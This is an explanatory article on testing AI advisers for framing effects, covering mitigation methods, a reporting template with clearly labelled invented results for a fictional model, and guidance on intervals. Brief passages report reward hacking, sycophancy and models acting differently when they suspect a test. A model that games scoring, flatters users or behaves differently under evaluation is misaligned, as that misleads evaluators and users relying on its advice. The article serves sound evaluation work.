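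The instruction to be objective may have weakened the model's preferences rather than strengthened the frames, although it seems to have made framing effects much worse. With only two options, random choices would produce flips 50% of the time. Nearly half of Llama's flips with this instruction came with only a small shift in its answer probabilities, which suggests that many choices were close to ties. A conference abstract on the same benchmark, *FRAGILE*, also reports that asking models to rely on values in the prompt did not reliably reduce flips.

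Steering can harm a model's other abilities. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to reduce several cognitive biases by 26% to 32%. Llama lost almost nothing on 25 other benchmarks, but Qwen lost up to 19 points.

### Training the model

Neither DeFrame nor VALIGN trains the model. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do, by changing how a model learns from people's preferences between pairs of answers. A second language model estimates the probability D that a preference reflects a cognitive bias, and the preference then gets the weight

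1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. Preferences that look biased therefore count for less in training.

On 2,900 held-out questions covering 29 biases, the trained version of Mistral 7B gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, hardly changed. The improvement depended on whether the second model could detect the bias. Scores on the four biases it detected least well rose by at most 1 point, so the average is a poor guide to any one bias, including framing. The method also needs an unbiased answer to score against, and a choice between two equally good plans doesn't have one.

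Consistency training avoids that need by rewarding a model for giving matching answers to related prompts. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for this approach but warn that it needs a second objective, such as accuracy, because a model could otherwise achieve consistency trivially. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards informative answers as well as consistent ones.

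The training also needs a target answer. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use the majority answer across 4 to 15 versions of a prompt, and report better agreement on prompt formats left out of training. A gain-loss pair has only two versions, so there is no majority when their answers differ. Adding more gain-worded versions would make the gain-worded answer the majority. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the target is the model's answer to the same question without the user's mistaken suggestion. A gain-loss pair has no such neutral version, but the answer to a prompt that states both outcomes could serve as the target.

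Training a model to be more consistent can also reinforce its misbehavior. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven consistency training methods to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. But each method increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs. A tester should therefore measure sycophancy before and after any consistency training.

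None of these training studies reports a framing gap for gain and loss prompts with equal expected values. A study measuring that gap would have to test the model on both wordings and scenarios that were absent from training, because a model trained on "save" and "lose" could learn to treat those two words alike and still respond differently to "keep" and "forfeit".

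## Reporting framing sensitivity in a model evaluation

A published framing result should let readers repeat the test, see how the advice changed and judge which uses the result applies to. The template below has a part for each purpose. All its numbers are invented and describe a company's test of a fictional model, Adviser X, which the company might use for medical, financial and business advice.

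### Part one: the test

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Model | Adviser X 2.1, version of 14 October 2026, through the developer's own service |
| Dates of the run | 9 to 11 November 2026 |
| Settings | Temperature 1, medium reasoning effort (640 reasoning tokens on average), limit of 4,000 tokens, the company's usual system prompt, no memory |
| Scenarios | 120, with 40 each in medicine, finance and business. Equal expected values. The gamble's chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, with 30 scenarios at each level |
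| Wording | The sure option states one outcome, with "exactly". The gamble states both |
| Responses | 10 per scenario and wording, half with each option first. The same number for matched paraphrases |
| Quality checks | 12 further scenarios in which one plan is plainly worse |
| Equivalence checks | A script compared all outcomes, and two people reviewed every pair. They rewrote nine pairs before the run |
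| Exclusions | None. Invalid answers stay in the totals |
| Fixed in advance | Tolerance of 10 points for each domain, in a plan published on 2 November 2026 |
| Testers | Company staff, with no ties to the developer |
| Files | All prompts, responses and analysis code |

A report needs to give the test dates and the provider as well as the model's name. Zhang and colleagues list identifiers such as "gpt-5", but a company can update the model behind a name like that. Two providers can also run the same model differently, for instance if one uses lower numerical precision to save money.

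Evaluators should report how many responses they excluded for each wording and whether the exclusions affected the result. Zhang and colleagues expected 20,160 responses, received 20,111 and kept 20,079. Their main analysis also required a valid answer to the neutral prompt, which isn't needed to compare gains and losses. Dropping that requirement changed the flip rate only from 32.41% to 32.44%.

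### Part two: the results

The first results table gives every kind of answer, including those that recommend nothing.

| Invented results, 1,200 responses per wording | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 60% | 53% |
| Gamble | 29% | 28% |
| No recommendation | 10% | 18% |
| Invalid | 1% | 1% |

The second breaks the results down by domain. The gaps and intervals are in percentage points, and the intervals come from resampling whole scenarios within each domain.

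| Invented results | Medicine | Finance | Business | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option, gain wording | 72% | 58% | 50% | 60% |
| Sure option, loss wording | 48% | 56% | 55% | 53% |
| Framing gap | 24 | 2 | −5 | 7 |
| 95% interval | 16 to 32 | −9 to 13 | −14 to 4 | 2 to 12 |
| 90% interval, for the tolerance | 17 to 31 | −7 to 11 | −12 to 2 | 3 to 11 |
| Standard deviation of true gaps across scenarios | 20 | 30 | 22 | 27 |
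| Flip rate | 40% | 42% | 35% | 39% |
| Disagreement between paraphrases | 33% | 36% | 33% | 34% |
| Same-prompt disagreement | 30% | 33% | 30% | 31% |

In medicine, the share of answers recommending neither plan rose from 13% under gain wording to 35% under loss wording. This 22-point rise accounts for most of the 24-point gap, and extra recommendations of the gamble account for the other 2 points.

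The report should also give the gap at each probability level. In this test, the gaps were 12, 9, 5 and 2 points when the gamble's chance of success was 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. These results don't establish a trend, even though the measured gap falls as the chance of success rises. Each figure rests on 30 scenarios and has an interval of about 11 points on either side, and the 10-point difference between the first and last levels has an interval from −5 to 25.

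### Part three: the claim and its scope

These results support a two-sentence summary:

> In 40 medical scenarios, Adviser X recommended the certain option in 72% of answers when the prompt described gains and 48% when it described the same outcomes as losses. This 24-point gap (95% interval 16 to 32) exceeds the company's 10-point tolerance. In finance and business the gaps were 2 and −5 points, but the test was too small to show whether they are within the tolerance.

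A statement of scope follows it:

The result applies to this model version and these settings, and to single questions in English that offer a certain option and a gamble of equal expected value, with exact probabilities stated. The test did not cover longer conversations, other kinds of framing, or the quality of the advice in close choices.

The summary leaves out the overall gap of 7 points, because nobody who uses the adviser in one domain would experience it.

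### Three misleading summaries of the same results

> Adviser X changes its advice 39% of the time when the wording changes from gains to losses.

The 39% is correct, but answers also differ often when the frame stays the same. A fair version would be "Answers differed in 39% of comparisons between gain and loss wording, against 34% between paraphrases in the same frame and 31% between repeats of one prompt." The 5-point difference between the first two figures doesn't measure how far the advice moved, because excess disagreement grows with the square of the gap between frames. The signed gap has to appear next to these percentages.

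> Framing has no effect on Adviser X's financial advice (p = 0.71).

The average gap in finance could be anywhere from −9 to 13 points, and the 90% interval extends past the tolerance. There is also direct evidence that wording matters in individual scenarios. The flip rate in finance is 9 points above same-prompt disagreement, almost as far above it as in medicine, and the true gaps vary widely between scenarios. Loss wording seems to push some financial recommendations towards the sure option and others away from it. The corrected sentence is "The test found no consistent direction in finance and could not rule out an average gap of more than 10 points, but wording did affect the advice in some scenarios."

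> Adviser X has a framing gap of 7 points, which is within the 10-point tolerance.

This has two mistakes. The interval for the overall gap reaches 11 points, so even the average has not passed. The company also set the tolerance for each domain, and medicine fails by a wide margin. The gap in medicine is 22 points larger than in finance, with an interval from 9 to 35, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An average over unlike domains also depends on how many scenarios the tester wrote for each. With 80 medical scenarios and 20 in each of the others, the same model would have an overall gap of 15.5 points. The correction is to report the three gaps separately, or to weight them by the requests a particular service receives and publish the weights.

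Averages in real studies can also hide differences between domains. ICE-GUARD's average framing flip rate was 5%, but the rate was 20.4% in finance and zero in education. Zhang and colleagues break their results down by model and probability level but pool healthcare, finance, education and law.

### What the intervals describe

A bootstrap can resample the scenarios or only the repeated answers within each scenario, and the choice can change the conclusion. For Adviser X in finance, resampling scenarios gives a 95% interval from −9 to 13 points. Keeping the 40 scenarios fixed and resampling only the answers gives about −3 to 7, which is within the tolerance. Both intervals are correct, but the narrower one only describes advice on those 40 scenarios. If a company published it without saying so, readers would think it showed that financial advice in general is stable.

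The US standards agency NIST makes the same distinction for tests with right answers. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces its February 2026 publication AI 800-3, separates *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from sampling questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST also demonstrates a kind of mixed regression that often gives narrower intervals but relies on more assumptions. It leaves the choice of method to the evaluator and argues that disclosing assumptions improves evaluations.

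Developers' charts often don't make clear what their error bars represent. Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, writes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that most of the error bars developers publish extend one standard error each way. Such a bar has about a 68% chance of containing the true value, though readers tend to treat it as near certain. Anthropic labelled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which, as Arawjo points out, doesn't tell readers whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. The label also suggests that the set of problems stayed fixed, yet Anthropic had argued in *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) that the quantity of interest is the average over all possible questions.

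An unlabelled error bar can be confusing. For Adviser X's overall result, a bar from 4 to 10 points could be a 95% interval for these 120 scenarios, or it could be one standard error either side of the estimate for scenarios in general. The 95% interval for scenarios in general is wider, from 2 to 12 points.

For a framing test, a clear figure would have one row per domain, with a point for the gap, a labelled 95% interval, a line at zero and a shaded band for the tolerance. Arawjo suggests fading the bar out beyond the 95% limits so that readers don't treat them as a sharp cutoff. If the figure compares two models, it should also plot the difference between their gaps. Separate bars can mislead readers about that difference, because two 95% intervals that only just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006 when the estimates are independent and equally precise.

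### Why publish the tolerance

A dated public plan shows readers that the tester set the tolerance before seeing the results. If the tester fixed it privately, readers can't tell it from one chosen afterwards. In finance, the 90% interval for Adviser X ends at 11 points, so a limit of 12 would have changed the verdict from "inconclusive" to "within tolerance". A reader who saw only the verdict would have no reason to suspect that the tester had chosen the limit to fit the result.

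The plan should also give the reason for the number. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's AI evaluation institute to start with the decision that a test will inform and the results that would change it. The company might write that it would not use the adviser in any domain where the gap exceeds 10 points. A hospital with a stricter limit can apply that limit to the published intervals.

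### Official guidance

None of the main 2026 guidelines from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sets a standard specifically for framing tests, but their general advice covers much of the template.

The draft AI 800-2, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, has a section on analysing and reporting results. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers.

 

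NAAIMES, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, followed in July with *Best Practice* (2026), which still links to the draft of AI 800-2. It asks evaluators to report uncertainty and to record the model version, provider, code version and all settings. It also describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that researchers settle their methods before collecting data. However, *Best Practice* doesn't cover the interpretation of results or "propensity evaluations", such as framing tests, which measure how likely a model is to respond in a certain way. Testers can follow its guidance on record-keeping but will have to look elsewhere for advice on baselines and tolerances.

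Models may behave differently when they suspect a test, so NAAIMES recommends reporting any responses in which a model voices that suspicion. For a framing test, the template should therefore include a count, for each wording, of these responses and of any that name the disease problem or the framing effect.

The network's members agree less about format. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* calls uncertainty estimates "critical" and recommends reporting each evaluation separately, with headline findings that non-specialists can understand. But the members did not agree on how flexible report templates should be. For a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, the domain table and the two-sentence summary might be enough, with a link to the rest.

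In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI Safety Institute favours openness by default but advises against releasing whole test sets, because later models may train on them. The case for publication is stronger than usual for a framing test, because readers can't judge whether two prompts are equivalent without seeing them. The faults in the outbreak and championship scenarios were found only because the researchers had published the wording. The tester can publish every pair behind the reported results and keep a second, unpublished set for the next model.

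### Consistent advice can still be bad

A framing gap measures how much a model's answers change with the wording, not whether they are right. In the invented test, each of the 12 quality checks included a plan that was worse whatever the user's attitude to risk. Adviser X recommended the worse plan in 18 of 120 responses under both gain and loss wording, so the framing gap was zero even though 15% of the advice was indefensible.

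Ranking models by their framing gaps can favour the model that gives worse advice. Suppose one model always recommends the worse plan, while another recommends the better plan 90% of the time under gain wording and 70% under loss wording. The first model has a gap of zero, compared with 20 percentage points for the second, but the second gives better advice under both wordings.

Close choices have no such answer key. Zhang and colleagues note that most of their scenarios don't specify the user's full preferences or a correct professional answer. They also note that their test of remedies did not show whether experts would agree with the advice or users would benefit from it. Stating both probabilities made the recommendations more uniform, which could mean that more users got good advice or more got bad advice. To find out, a tester could ask doctors or financial advisers to rate a sample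 of answers without knowing which wording produced them, and report the ratings separately from the gap.

An evaluation can also check whether recommendations fit the user's stated preferences. Suppose the company with 900 threatened orders adds that losing all of them would bankrupt it, and that it will accept at most a one-in-four chance of that. The gamble is the wrong recommendation because it has a 60% chance of losing everything. An adviser that recommends it under both wordings has a framing gap of zero, even though it ignored the company's instructions.
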